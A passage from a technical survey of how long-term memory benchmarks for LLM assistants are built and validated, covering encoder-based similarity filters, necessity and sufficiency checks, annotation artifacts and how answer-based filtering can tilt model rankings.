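If each unrelated turn has a 1% chance of outscoring the cue, the chance that at least one does is 8% in a history of eight turns and 99% in one of 500. Chen and Wang saw this effect when they set a cosine threshold that at least one irrelevant memory exceeded in 5% of cases with eight stored messages. With 2,048 messages, this rose to 87%. The same cue-query pair can therefore leak badly in a short dialogue and hardly at all in a long one, so developers who filter pairs before they know the length of the history measure only part of what determines leakage.

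Even in a long history, a message written by a model told to be indirect can still be similar enough to the relevant memory for a search to find it. Chen and Wang also searched 2,048 stored messages using the everyday messages that their model had written to replace direct questions. The relevant memory was in the top five results for 36% of these messages, compared with 65% of the direct questions and about 0.2% expected by chance.

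### Placing a decoy next to the cue

A test can also make similarity unhelpful by including a memory that resembles the question more than the needed memory does. *Towards Root Memory* (Ding, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) introduces IMLogic, a benchmark with 2,216 questions about 20 long conversations. Each question relates to two memories. One resembles the question but isn't enough to answer it well, and the other matters more but looks less relevant. For example, when a user who likes fish tanks asks for something related to them, the more important memory is that the user's cat may harm fish in an open-top tank.

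The average MiniLM cosine similarity between the question and the important memory is 0.213 for short memory entries and 0.292 for passages of dialogue. The decoy scores higher, at about 0.44 for entries (a difference of 0.223) and 0.47 for passages (a difference of 0.178). A model and human experts selected these items without using MiniLM, so the low scores aren't a by-product of filtering with it.

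The figures can't be compared directly with those from TriggerBench because every encoder has its own scale. Under bge-base, even a query and unrelated filler have a cosine of around 0.47, so a score of 0.213 doesn't necessarily mean less overlap than one of 0.464. A cut-off that is strict for one encoder may be meaningless for another. The gap between the cue and decoy scores, or between the cue and filler scores, is more informative than either score alone.

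The decoy makes failures harder to interpret, because IMLogic tests both whether a system can find a distant memory and whether it can resist an attractive but insufficient one. In the exam item, a decoy might be a remark that the user loves crime series. A system could fail because it relied too much on that remark, even if it would have found the exam in a history without it.

### Why a filter needs checking with another encoder

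If developers discard all pairs that score high under MiniLM, the remaining pairs will have low MiniLM scores whatever their real similarity, so measuring them again with MiniLM would provide no further evidence that overlap is low.

A simple model shows the problem. Suppose a pair has a true closeness $t$, and two encoders estimate it with errors $e_A$ and $e_B$:

$$s_A=t+e_A\qquad s_B=t+e_B$$

A filter keeps the pairs for which $s_A$ is below some cut-off $c$. Some of these pairs really are far apart. Others are closer, but encoder A happened to underrate them. Among the retained pairs, the average of $e_A$ is therefore below zero. If the second encoder's errors are independent and average zero, they still average zero after the filtering:

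$$E[e_A\mid s_A<c]<0\qquad E[e_B\mid s_A<c]=0$$

Encoder B thus gives a fairer estimate and tends to show more similarity than encoder A. If cue and query are still no closer than unrelated turns under encoder B, the filter has probably removed real similarity and not just the similarity that encoder A measures.

Li and colleagues ran this check on InMind, LoCoMo, LoCoMo-Plus and LongMemEval with BGE-small, an encoder they hadn't used for filtering. They compared each query's similarity to the decisive memory with its similarity to background turns. InMind showed virtually no separation between the two similarities, while in the other three benchmarks the decisive memory tended to be closer to the query than the background turns were.

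This is unsurprising for LoCoMo and LongMemEval, since many of their questions are direct requests for a fact. The result for LoCoMo-Plus is more interesting because its pairs had already passed a filter based on MPNet. The filter's cut-off may have been lenient, or MPNet's similarity scores may have been too low for some pairs that BGE-small then placed closer together. Style could also contribute, since models wrote both the cues and the queries, and the two may resemble each other more than they resemble the LoCoMo conversations around them. Li and colleagues show the comparison only as a chart, without giving numbers for the size of the separation, so it isn't clear how much the separation would help a retrieval system.

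The check also depends on how much the second encoder differs from the first. Real encoders learn from overlapping collections of text and make some of the same errors, so $e_A$ and $e_B$ aren't fully independent. BGE-small and MiniLM are both small models. The InMind experiments include a harder test with a much larger encoder.

### Whether the filter builds in the result

An obvious objection to InMind is that it is circular. If developers discard the pairs that a similarity search can connect, systems that rely on similarity search will fail on the remaining pairs. The failure would then result from how the developers chose the pairs, and readers would learn little from it about memory systems.

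The relevant measure is *target recall*, the share of tasks in which the user's fact reaches the model's context after the indirect query. An LLM judge decides this without seeing the answer. Plain retrieval with MiniLM reached 0.8%, or one task out of 125. It fetched five of 487 pieces of conversation, so a random choice would have reached about 1%. MiniLM had helped to choose the items and then retrieved no better than chance, so the objection is correct for this setup.

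A larger encoder, text-embedding-3-large, gives better evidence because it was not used in the filtering. Its vectors have 3,072 numbers, eight times as many as MiniLM's. With this encoder, target recall for plain retrieval rose to 6.4%. Across six memory systems, the range rose from 0.8–5.6% to 2.4–12.0%, and every system improved. The same systems answered between 76% and 100% of direct questions about the fact, so they had stored it in most cases.

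If InMind's items were hard only because of MiniLM's quirks, the larger encoder should have found far more of the facts. The increase suggests that some similarity survived the filter, including some that BGE-small hadn't detected, but how much is uncertain. An expert checked 100 of the judge's verdicts on target recall and found that the judge had credited an absent fact in three of them, which matters when the recall rates are only a few per cent.

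Li and colleagues' paper contains a reply to the circularity objection, though they don't use that term. They define an implicit association as a pair in which the memory is necessary for a good answer, the memory is far from the query under common similarity measures, and background knowledge connects the two. On this view, the filter enforces the definition. They also point out that the filter uses only the text of the items and the background history, never a system's answers, so they couldn't have kept items because systems had failed them. They take the results with the larger encoder as evidence that the fault lies in the method, which has to select memories before the model can reason about them. An encoder may learn to associate grapefruit with certain drugs if enough texts mention them together, but few texts do this for many medical, legal and religious connections.

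The argument about answers is the weakest part of this reply. A filter that uses MiniLM scores can predict a MiniLM retriever's output without access to it, because the retriever ranks memories by the same scores. The definition is a better defence, but it limits InMind to measuring how systems do on distant pairs, not how often such pairs come up in ordinary use. Retrieval would presumably have done much better on the 700 discarded candidates, but the published scores cover only the 125 retained tasks.

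The filter also can't fully explain the results of A-RAG, a system that writes its own searches over up to 15 rounds. The filter compared the cue only with the user's original wording, not with searches the system might write. For the question about lilies, a search such as "does the user keep a cat?" would match the cue closely. A-RAG could have run such a search, but its target recall was only 5.6% with MiniLM and 11.2% with the larger encoder. To write that search, it would first have had to identify cats among all the things that lilies might endanger.

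A memory system can answer most of these items. Li and colleagues tested a plain text file of at most 200 lines, which a model updated after each session and which stayed visible at all times. With this file, the model answered 68.8% of the indirect queries correctly, compared with at most 16.0% for any retrieval setup and 84.0% when it saw the cue directly. The result shows that the filter did not leave only unusable items, although a system without a search step could be expected to do well on items that defeat searches.

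The objection is weaker against LoCoMo-Plus, where models that do no retrieval also score poorly. GPT-4o answered 21.1% of the new items correctly when it read the whole conversation, 12.3–15.6% with retrieval, and 14.9–17.2% with dedicated memory systems. The similarity filter may account for some of the gap between reading everything and searching, but most of the failures remain even when the cue is in the model's context. Low overlap could still contribute to those failures, because a model that reads the whole text may also rely on repeated words to connect a query with its cue. In TriggerBench, GPT-4o's accuracy on rule items stayed near 90% at 100,000 tokens, while its accuracy on the three categories with almost no shared words fell sharply.

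Developers can avoid much of this dispute by keeping pairs with different degrees of similarity and reporting the results for each degree separately. TriggerBench partly does this by including the rule items. A benchmark like InMind could do the same by scoring systems on a sample of the discarded candidates, after removing those that give away their own answers. Readers could then see how quickly retrieval fails as the cue and the query become less alike.

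## Testing whether the question can be answered without the dialogue

A model may answer a query correctly without having seen its cue, even when the query and cue share no words and every encoder places them far apart. To find such items, developers ask the question without the dialogue and count the correct answers.

### What can replace the cue

A model can sometimes answer acceptably from common sense alone, as when a cautious model advises anyone against a long series. If it replies "Sure, but if you have exams or deadlines coming up, maybe wait", it even mentions the hidden exam, and a lenient judge would accept the reply. One InMind user says they are experiencing domestic violence and later asks about places that offer temporary accommodation. A model that knows nothing about the user would probably still include domestic-violence shelters in its list.

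Multiple-choice items can also leak through their options. If the exam item had three short, cheerful replies and a longer one that suggested waiting until June, the longer one would stand out even to a model that didn't remember the exam. *EvoArena* (2026), a benchmark for memory that has to keep up with changes, lists common sense, artifacts in the options and stylistic imbalance as routes to the right answer. Its developers test each question twice, first with no context and then with only the user's profile. The second test catches answers that follow from a stereotype. If a model can answer a useful question with no context, they rewrite the options and repeat both tests.

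In an ordinary exam, a model that picks the right option without seeing the question may still be using knowledge that the exam tests. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a soda can listed with Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might work out that the question is probably about recycling, which takes some of the tested knowledge. The toolkit therefore flags a question only if models pick the right option from the options alone and can't reconstruct the question. In a memory benchmark, success on the options alone is a fault even if the model can reconstruct the question, because a model that infers the user's cat from the options hasn't remembered anything.

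### The necessity check step by step

A necessity check has four steps:

1. **Hide the cue.** The model sees the query, with the answer options if there are any.
2. **Sample answers.** One or more models answer the query, $n$ times in total.
3. **Judge them.** A program compares the chosen options with the key, or an LLM judge reads the replies.
4. **Apply a discard rule.** The developers drop the item if at least $k$ of the $n$ answers are right.

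Most developers hide the whole history, which is simple but misses leaks outside the cue. If the exam user also mentions revision timetables in an unrelated session, the query passes the check when tested alone, even though a system could find the answer from that session without the cue. Deleting only the cue would catch this.

The judge needs to apply the same criteria in this check as in the final test. When the cello user says they have arrived, a model without the cue might reply, "Check that you have all your belongings." If the judge accepted this reply, almost every item about a taxi would fail the check, but if it rejected the reply here and accepted it in the final test, it would give credit for a guess.

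The effect of the discard rule can be calculated. Let $p$ be the probability that a single answer without the cue is right, and assume that the answers are independent. The item stays in the benchmark if fewer than $k$ answers are right:

$$P(\text{keep})=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

### How much the discard rules differ

For TriggerBench, Zhang and colleagues show GPT-4.1 only the query, sample five answers at a temperature of 0.8, and remove the item if the model can guess the intended reminder. They don't say how many of the five guesses have to be right. If one is enough, $k=1$ and the formula becomes $(1-p)^5$, so a query that elicits the right reminder 10% of the time has a $0.9^5$, or 0.59, probability of staying. If three were needed, the same query would have a 0.99 probability of staying.

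CUE-Mem's check uses two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GPT-5.4-mini. Hu and colleagues discard a question only if all six of the models' answers are right, so the probability of keeping it is $1-p^6$, where $p$ is the probability that an answer is right without the history. A question that the models answer correctly 80% of the time without the history is kept with a probability of $1-0.8^6$, or 0.74.

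Other benchmarks fall in between. *RECON* (2026), which tests reasoning over long case files, drops a question if at least two of three models answer it correctly without the file. This removed 190 of 1,604 questions. SeedRG, the method for generating test questions in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, rejects a question if any of three answers is right. The table shows the probability that an item is kept under each rule.

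| Discard the item if | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 25% | $p$ = 50% | $p$ = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of 5 answers is right (TriggerBench, strict reading) | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |
| Any of 3 answers is right (SeedRG) | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| At least 2 of 3 answers are right (RECON) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| All 6 answers are right (CUE-Mem) | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

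A looser rule than TriggerBench's makes sense for CUE-Mem because its questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time. If one right answer out of six were enough to discard a question, random guessing would remove 82% of sound questions. CUE-Mem's rule requires all six answers to be right, so guessing removes only one in 4,096. In TriggerBench, the model has to come up with the reminder itself, so it is rarely right by luck and a strict rule discards few sound questions.

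Five failed guesses are still weak evidence that a query is clean, because they are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true guessing rate of up to 45%. Developers would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of catching a query that models guess 10% of the time. Missing such a query matters little, because it adds little to any model's score. Under the strict TriggerBench rule, a candidate item with guessing rate $p$ adds an expected guessing credit of $p(1-p)^5$ to the benchmark, which never exceeds 0.07. Under CUE-Mem's rule, the maximum is 0.62, for questions that models guess about 72% of the time.

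A target for the average score can also be too lenient. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) tested 779 questions on three frontier models given only each film's title and year. The models got 39–41% right. The developers then rebuilt the question set, starting with the questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and adding more until the average score reached 25%, the level of random guessing. This left out 151 questions and kept 628. For the average to fall that far, all three models must have answered nearly all of the 151 correctly. Questions that two of the three models had answered correctly therefore stayed in, offset in the average by questions that all three had got wrong.

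### What CUE-Mem's filter left behind

The calculation for CUE-Mem assumes six independent answers, but Hu and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0 with a fixed seed, so the three answers from each model were probably close to identical. If they were identical, the rule amounts to asking each model once, which makes it stricter than it looks. A question that each model has an 80% chance of getting right then stays with a probability of 0.36 instead of 0.74, and lucky guesses will remove one sound question in 16.

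The filter removed 525 of 2,380 questions, or 22%. Random guessing would account for fewer than one of these if all the answers were independent, and for about 150 if each model repeated the same answer on every run. Most of the 525 were probably answerable without the dialogue, unless the two models tend to pick the same option when they can't infer the answer.

On the remaining questions, accuracy without the history is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen scores 30.0% on questions with openly stated evidence and 25.7% on those with implicit evidence, and GPT-5.4-mini scores 29.3% and 27.7%. At most about 9% of the questions with openly stated evidence could be ones that Qwen answers correctly 80% of the time without the history, assuming it guesses on the rest.

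But these two models also did the filtering, so some of this success is automatic. Counting the 525 discarded questions as right answers puts the models' accuracy before filtering at roughly 44%. RECON reports the same kind of score for its own filter models and calls it a "downward-biased floor by construction". A better test would use a model that took no part in the filtering, but Hu and colleagues' main results include no such score.

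The filter also skipped the 819 questions whose right answer is that the history doesn't specify. Hu and colleagues exempted them because the refusal phrase gives the answer away. Without the history, Qwen gets 71–75% of these questions right and GPT-5.4-mini 43–52%. At those rates, the filter would have removed at most about half of them, and many of the removals would have been unjustified, since refusing is sensible when there is no history to consult. Hu and colleagues rightly leave these questions, nearly a third of the benchmark, out of the average memory score.

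### Classifiers that see only part of an item

A model that answers one question at a time can miss patterns across a dataset. Researchers find these patterns by training a classifier on only part of each item and testing whether it can predict the answer. If the classifier can, the dataset contains *annotation artifacts*, regularities that come from how people or models wrote the items rather than from the task.

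Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, applied this test to natural language inference, a task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Nobody should be able to tell which from the hypothesis alone. Proebsting and Poliak took premises from SNLI, a dataset for which paid online workers wrote the hypotheses, and gave language models the same instructions as the workers. Each of three models wrote more than 130,000 hypotheses for training and 6,525 for evaluation. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with fewer than 80% of its labels in a sample.

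They then trained two classifiers, Naive Bayes and BERT, on the hypotheses alone. Naive Bayes only counts words, while BERT is a small language model that also uses their order. Random guessing would get about a third right. The accuracies in the table come from a shorter paper by the same researchers, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). Each classifier was trained and tested on hypotheses from the same writer.

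| Writer of the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT | A give-away word for contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 64% | 72% | "sleeping" (84% of its uses) |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% | "bench" (87%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 91% | "celebrity" (92%) |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% | "swimming" (92%) |

A give-away word is one that nearly always comes with the same label. Proebsting and Poliak measured this as the share of a word's occurrences that carry the label, and listed words with a share of at least 80%:

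$$p(l\mid w)=\frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

GPT-4 often made its false statements about a picture by putting the people in water, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs in more than 10,000 of its contradictions. Of the hypotheses containing "outdoors", 97% followed from the premise, while 94% of those containing "friends" neither followed from it nor contradicted it. Some of the words that gave away the label came from the example in the prompt. Using only ten words, the simple classifier exceeded 60% accuracy on every model-written dataset but barely beat the baseline on SNLI.

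The classifiers also worked on hypotheses from a writer they weren't trained on. BERT trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on human ones. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain the same telltale patterns as the online workers', only more consistently. The models in this study date from 2023 and their output was unfiltered, so the exact figures are a poor guide to a current benchmark. But dialogues have the same underlying problem, which is that a generator completes the same writing task in the same way thousands of times.

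Whether a dialogue benchmark can be answered without the dialogue depends on its design. In TriggerBench's items about forgotten objects, the control version ends with exactly the same query as the original, so a classifier that sees only the query can't learn when a reminder is due. For the rule items, Zhang and colleagues change the query, for example from an $80 order to a $30 order when the spending limit is $50. A classifier could in principle learn that larger sums call for a reminder, although the benchmark is small for training one.

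Multiple-choice benchmarks are the easiest to test this way. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), models trained on the answer options alone reached 61% on a copy of MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, whose questions and options were all written by a language model. On SuperGPQA, which people and models built together, they reached 34%, compared with 10% for guessing.

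The paper also shows that a trained model can find patterns in the answer options that a prompted model misses. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text. Models that are only prompted with the options score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but after training on the options they score higher on GoldenSwag (93%) than on HellaSwag (87%). A benchmark could therefore pass a check like CUE-Mem's and still have options with a recognisable style. An off-the-shelf assistant may never exploit that style, but a system tuned on similar items could.

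### Why telling the generator not to leak isn't enough

SeedRG tests the same idea on factual questions, hiding a set of documents instead of a conversation. It takes an existing question, maps the chain of facts needed to answer it and replaces the names with invented ones of the same type. For example, a question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer becomes one about the singer of Mellow Vibes Harmony. The generator, GPT-4o-mini, then puts the new question to a model three times without the documents. If any answer is right, SeedRG tries other names.

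For comparison, the researchers asked a model to write new questions directly. They told it to use entirely different names and facts, and to write questions that nobody could answer without the documents. One of its questions was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, and a model without documents correctly answered "Mexican".

| Share of questions answered correctly without documents | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
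|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 50–75% | 39–82% | 31–77% |
| Written directly, with instructions not to leak | 19–39% | 31–53% | 18–38% |
| SeedRG | 1–14% | 13–17% | 4–16% |

Each range covers three source datasets. The samples contain only 70 to 100 questions each, so the lowest figure is a single right answer out of 74. The abstract claims a reduction in leakage of at least 78%, but the detailed results for Claude show reductions of 71% on one dataset and 67% on another. Even so, the results clearly show that instructions reduced leakage but left a lot of it, while invented names and a necessity check together removed most of the rest. The study doesn't separate the effects of the names and the check.

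Some of the remaining leakage may come from guessing. The highest rates for GPT-5, Claude and Gemini are all on QASC, a multiple-choice dataset with eight options, where guessing would give 12.5% if SeedRG kept all eight. The rest may come from using a small model in the pipeline, because a question that GPT-4o-mini can't answer may be easy for GPT-5.

SeedRG also illustrates that an unanswerable question always passes a necessity check. Given the right documents, GPT-5 answered 84% of the original questions from HotpotQA, one of the three datasets, but only 43% of SeedRG's versions. Developers therefore also need a sufficiency check, which tests whether the question can be answered with the source material.

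The method only partly carries over to dialogues. An invented user's exam is already absent from any training data, so new names would not help. The leak in a dialogue is more often the general advice that a model gives to everyone. The equivalent of changing a name is to change the situation so that the same query calls for a different answer, as TriggerBench's control versions do. With its reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.2 gave the right reminder in 98% of the ordinary items but stayed appropriately quiet in only 44% of the controls. A model that warns this readily can score points on items that have passed a necessity check with the more reserved GPT-4.1.

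### How filtering on answers can tilt a benchmark

Filtering questions by a model's answers also changes how that model compares with others. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, take a test with 1,000 four-option questions. Each remembers the relevant cue half the time and otherwise guesses, so both score 62.5%. The developers then run a necessity check with A alone and discard the 250 questions it guesses correctly. If A repeats its guesses in the real test, every guess on the remaining 750 questions is wrong, so A scores 50% while B still scores 62.5%. CUE-Mem's rule distorts the comparison much less. If the developers discard only the questions that both models guess correctly, A and B each score 60%, while an equally good model that wasn't used in the filter scores 62.5%.

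*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) reviews experiments on *adversarial filtering*, in which developers remove the examples that a chosen model finds easy. The filtered sets were harder for every model, and the ranking depended on which model the developers had used to filter. A model ranked lower when they had used its own base model. Some of the changes in ranking may be noise, because filtering also pushed all scores towards chance level, where small differences decide the order.

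In TriggerBench, GPT-4.1 ran the necessity check and also appears in the results. This puts it at a disadvantage, because the check removed items that GPT-4.1 would have guessed but kept those that only other models would guess. The sufficiency check has the opposite effect, because it also used GPT-4.1 and favours items that this model can solve. In CUE-Mem, the two filter models also answer the questions for all the text-based memory systems in the main comparison. These systems share a disadvantage, so comparisons between them should be fairly reliable, but comparisons with a model that wasn't used as a filter would be less so.

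The risk is greater when developers select items that models get wrong with all the information available. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions about a large collection of documents, used both kinds of filter. Its developers first removed questions that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could answer from memory, which left 246. They then gave agents based on the same two models access to the documents, and moved the questions that both answered correctly to an easier set. At least one of the agents had failed each of the 133 questions that remained. Selecting questions this way also tends to keep faulty ones, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong.

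A necessity check can also go out of date. OfficeQA Pro notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, released after the filtering, can answer some of the remaining questions from memory. For dialogues about invented users, newer models may instead get better at guessing what kind of cue a test is likely to contain. Developers would have to repeat the check with each generation of models.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem in InMind, whose filters never use a system's answers. Instead, experts judge whether the user's fact changes the right answer. Li and colleagues argue that testing a system on the final set is therefore no different from having run only those tasks from the start.

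The drawback is that some guessable items stay in the test. With the MiniLM encoder, plain retrieval delivered the needed fact in one of the 125 tasks, but the judge accepted 12 answers, so the model gave at least 11 of them without seeing the fact. With the larger encoder, the fact arrived in eight tasks and the judge accepted 20 answers, the best result for any retrieval setup, but the model gave at least 12 of those without the fact. Some may be errors by the judge, but guessing probably explains many of them. The main finding still holds because the model did far better when it saw the fact, but guessable items make small differences between memory systems hard to interpret.

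Developers could keep InMind's neutral selection and still measure guessing by fixing the set of items first, then running every model on the queries alone and publishing that score next to the ordinary one. Readers could then subtract each model's guessing rate from its ordinary score, and no item would be dropped because a model had guessed the answer.

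## Checking that the cue is implicit and still sufficient

A writer who hides a cue has to leave the key inference to the reader but still supply enough evidence for it. This makes unanswerable queries a particular risk, and they always pass a necessity check. Developers therefore check both that the dialogue doesn't state the inference and that a reader who has the cue can make it.

### What benchmarks mean by "implicit"

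In LoCoMo-Plus, the implicit part is a state, goal, value or cause that a reader infers from a remark. The user who gives up sugary drinks after a cousin's diabetes diagnosis never mentions worrying about their own health, but most readers would infer it. Sometimes the reader has little to infer, as with the exam user, who states the goal almost word for word.

InMind usually doesn't require a system to infer anything about the user. For example, a user states a nut allergy plainly, and the system has to connect the allergy to macarons using general knowledge.

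Neither kind of cue would count as implicit in CUE-Mem. Hu and colleagues use "implicit" only for evidence that no sentence in the dialogue contains, such as an object at the edge of a photo or a sound behind the user's voice. In one history, the user records voice messages about cycling, a mint plant and a cat while somebody chops and fries food in the background. The later question is which of four pictures fits the user's cooking habits.

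*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue* (Wang, Zhu and Ning, 2026) uses "implicit" in another sense. Its benchmark, UC-Bench, tests whether models notice that a new request clashes with an earlier one. For example, a user asks for a travel plan for their wife and kids, and later adds a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The user states both requests openly but never says that the second is a change of plan.

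A system's score on one of these benchmarks is therefore little guide to its score on the others. A memory system that stores only transcripts could do well on InMind, but it would have no access to CUE-Mem's kitchen sounds.

### Checks that the inference stays unstated

The simplest check is a list of banned words. Chen and Wang made their queries implicit by replacing direct questions with everyday messages, and they used such a list to check the messages. They gave Qwen2.5-14B each question and its answer and asked it for a first-person message that someone might send during an everyday task. They told it not to ask about the memory, give the answer or use the phrases "remember" or "did I". A program then dropped any message that contained the answer, "remember", "did I" or "I told you", or that had fewer than ten characters. This removed 34 of the 419 messages.

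This kind of filter catches only exact matches. If the answer were "Business Administration", it would miss "my business degree". Chen and Wang read a random sample and judged most of the messages acceptable. However, many opened with "I should check", and a few were too vague to bring any particular memory to mind. A list of banned phrases can't detect vagueness. It could block the stock opening, but the generator would probably start repeating another. The stock opening matters because it is close to a request to look something up, so a system could learn to treat it as a signal.

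Hu and colleagues instead use thresholds to limit how close in meaning the dialogue may come to the hidden target and how much of the picture the target may fill. The object must still be recognisable. A background sound has to be audible without drowning out the speech, and the transcript must not mention it. The team doesn't publish the threshold values. It also hasn't yet reported how many candidates failed for each reason, so it isn't clear how many of the 42.8% that failed the automatic checks had leaks and how many had, say, corrupted audio. Size is also only a rough measure of how noticeable an object is, since a small red guitar in an otherwise empty corner would stand out.

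For LoCoMo-Plus, people judge whether a cue is "memory-worthy". Li and colleagues require that the information lasts or constrains later behaviour, that a reader can't trivially infer it from the immediate context, and that an assistant would plausibly benefit from remembering it. The exam passes because it affects the user's plans for weeks, while a remark about eating toast for breakfast would fail. Reviewers apply these criteria before any query exists, so a final review of the finished cue-query pairs asks whether a helpful reply requires the cue. The sugary-drinks item passed both reviews, although its query hardly needs the cue.

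The experts who reviewed InMind applied a stricter standard, under which the user's fact had to change the right answer, not merely be worth mentioning, and a careful reader wouldn't dispute the connection. Not every item clearly meets it. When the user who has accepted a job at Google asks about Apple stock, the expected answer mentions a possible conflict of interest, depending on the user's role. Many careful readers would probably call that worth mentioning at most.

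### When an implicit item is merely ambiguous

The chopping and frying in the CUE-Mem history might come from a partner who does all the cooking. A system that declined to say anything about the user's habits would then be right, but the benchmark would mark it wrong. Hu and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the cues and by introducing every pet and relative openly, so a meow is never the only evidence of a cat. Repeated cues are less likely to be a coincidence, but they could still come from a partner who cooks every day.

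The jazz show has an innocent explanation too, since the parents might have booked a babysitter. Wang and colleagues want the assistant to ask for clarification, which suits an uncertain case better than a warning. But their labels still depend on a judgement that the two requests conflict.

Their results show how hard it is to tell whether a model missed a conflict because the conflict was ambiguous or because the model failed. On a small preliminary set, 16 models replied to the user with the earlier request in view. They recognised 19.8% of the conflicts on average, and the best model recognised 31.7%. When the models instead had to classify the message as normal dialogue, an explicit revision or an implicit conflict, they found 25.0% on average and the best found 53.3%. GPT-5.5 did worse when classifying than when replying, falling from 30.0% to 11.7%. The four models whose errors the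 team examined mostly classed the missed conflicts as normal dialogue.

Either the models overlook real conflicts or many of the conflicts are debatable. The annotators recorded the reason for each conflict, and models that gave the same reason were more likely to choose the right label, which suggests that overlooking the reason is part of the problem. A small model trained on similar synthetic data also beat Claude Opus 4.8 on the full benchmark, so the labels follow a learnable pattern. But that pattern might be the annotators' own convention, which other readers wouldn't share.

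### The sufficiency check

A simple model shows why a low score is hard to interpret without a sufficiency check. Let $r$ be the share of items on which a system finds the cue, $s$ its accuracy when the cue is in plain view and $g$ its accuracy without the cue. If these don't depend on each other, its expected score is

$$P(\text{correct}) = r\,s + (1-r)\,g$$

Suppose the system scores 26% and none of its correct answers are lucky guesses. It might have found 26% of the cues in a benchmark where every item is answerable, or every cue in a benchmark where only 26% of the items are answerable. A sufficiency check distinguishes these cases by estimating $s$, the share of answerable items.

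For TriggerBench, Zhang and colleagues use the check as a filter, with a chance to repair each item:

1. They cut the dialogue down to the turns that contain the cue and the query.
2. GPT-4.1 answers at a temperature of 0, under the same scoring rules as in the final test.
3. The researchers read the failures and fix unclear wording or gaps in the logic.
4. The repaired item takes the test again. If it or its control version still fails, they discard the whole blueprint.

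The team reports how many blueprints it discarded but not how many it repaired, which would be more informative about the generator. GPT-4.1 solved every surviving item in its shortest form, so its drop to 73.4% on the ordinary items in full dialogues is mostly due to the turns in between. Some of the drop may be random variation, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.6 in the final test.

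Passing an open-book test is easier than noticing a connection in real use, because a reader who sees two messages side by side is likely to look for a link between them. The system prompt, the standing instructions for the model under test, also helps. It tells the model to watch for objects the user might forget, approaching time commitments, rules about to be broken and unfinished tasks, which correspond to four of TriggerBench's five categories. Zhang and colleagues describe the prompt as general-purpose, but this list makes the items less implicit than the dialogues alone would. An assistant without the prompt might well fail items that passed the check. The prompt for the software items is vaguer and tells the model only to bring up anything that could cause a problem.

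InMind reports sufficiency as a score and doesn't use it to filter items. With the user's fact in view, GPT-5-mini answered 105 of the 125 indirect queries correctly, or 84.0% (95% CI 76.6–89.4%). When a retrieval system had to find the fact, the score was at most 16.0% (95% CI 10.6–23.4%). The intervals are far apart, so retrieval causes most of the failures. The 20 items that GPT-5-mini failed remain in the benchmark, so 84.0% is a fairer ceiling than 100%. With the text file that stayed visible at all times, the score was 68.8%, about four-fifths of that ceiling.

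The 16.0% partly depends on the scoring rule. The judge was supposed to accept a reply only if the user's fact was in the model's context and the reply contained the right warning. Li and colleagues also rescored the same replies with a judge that was given no context and checked only for the warning. The best retrieval system then reached 29.6%, and GPT-5-mini with the fact in its context reached 85.6%. This narrows the gap from 68 points to 56 but doesn't change the conclusion.

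CUE-Mem provides human scores as evidence that the cues are sufficient. People who read the full histories correctly answered 83.2% of the questions with explicit evidence and 82.8% of those with implicit evidence. The best memory systems reached only 38.5% on the implicit questions with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41.9% with GPT-5.4-mini. Hu and colleagues conclude that ambiguity isn't the main reason for the systems' low scores. However, these readers had text descriptions in place of the pictures and recordings, so they could read about a cue, such as a yoga mat by the wall, without having to notice it themselves. The team also tested people with the original media and got quite different results.

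| What people received | Explicit evidence | Implicit evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, with media described in text | 83.2% | 82.8% |
| Only the relevant evidence, in text | 90.8% | 86.5% |
| Full history, with the original media | 80.2% | 54.2% |
| Only the relevant evidence, with the original media | 94.2% | 87.9% |

The 87.9% score is the best evidence that the cues are sufficient, because it shows that people can interpret the real pictures and sounds once they know which ones matter. The 54.2% score shows that they often miss the cues in a full history, which contains 136 pictures and recordings on average. Qwen3-Omni, a model that can process images and sound, came close to the human scores when it searched through text descriptions and then examined the original media. It scored 79.3% on explicit evidence and 51.4% on implicit evidence.

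The human score of 82.8% is still a useful comparison for systems that read the same descriptions. But the wording of a description affects how much of the cue it includes. For questions that depend on images, more detailed captions raised the memory systems' average score on implicit evidence from 26.9% to 46.4%. Scores on a benchmark that converts pictures into text therefore depend partly on the captions.

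### What a matched explicit version adds

A sufficiency check removes both the filler and the need to search for the cue, so it can't show how much of a model's difficulty comes from the cue being implicit. To measure that, developers need an explicit version of the same item in the same dialogue.

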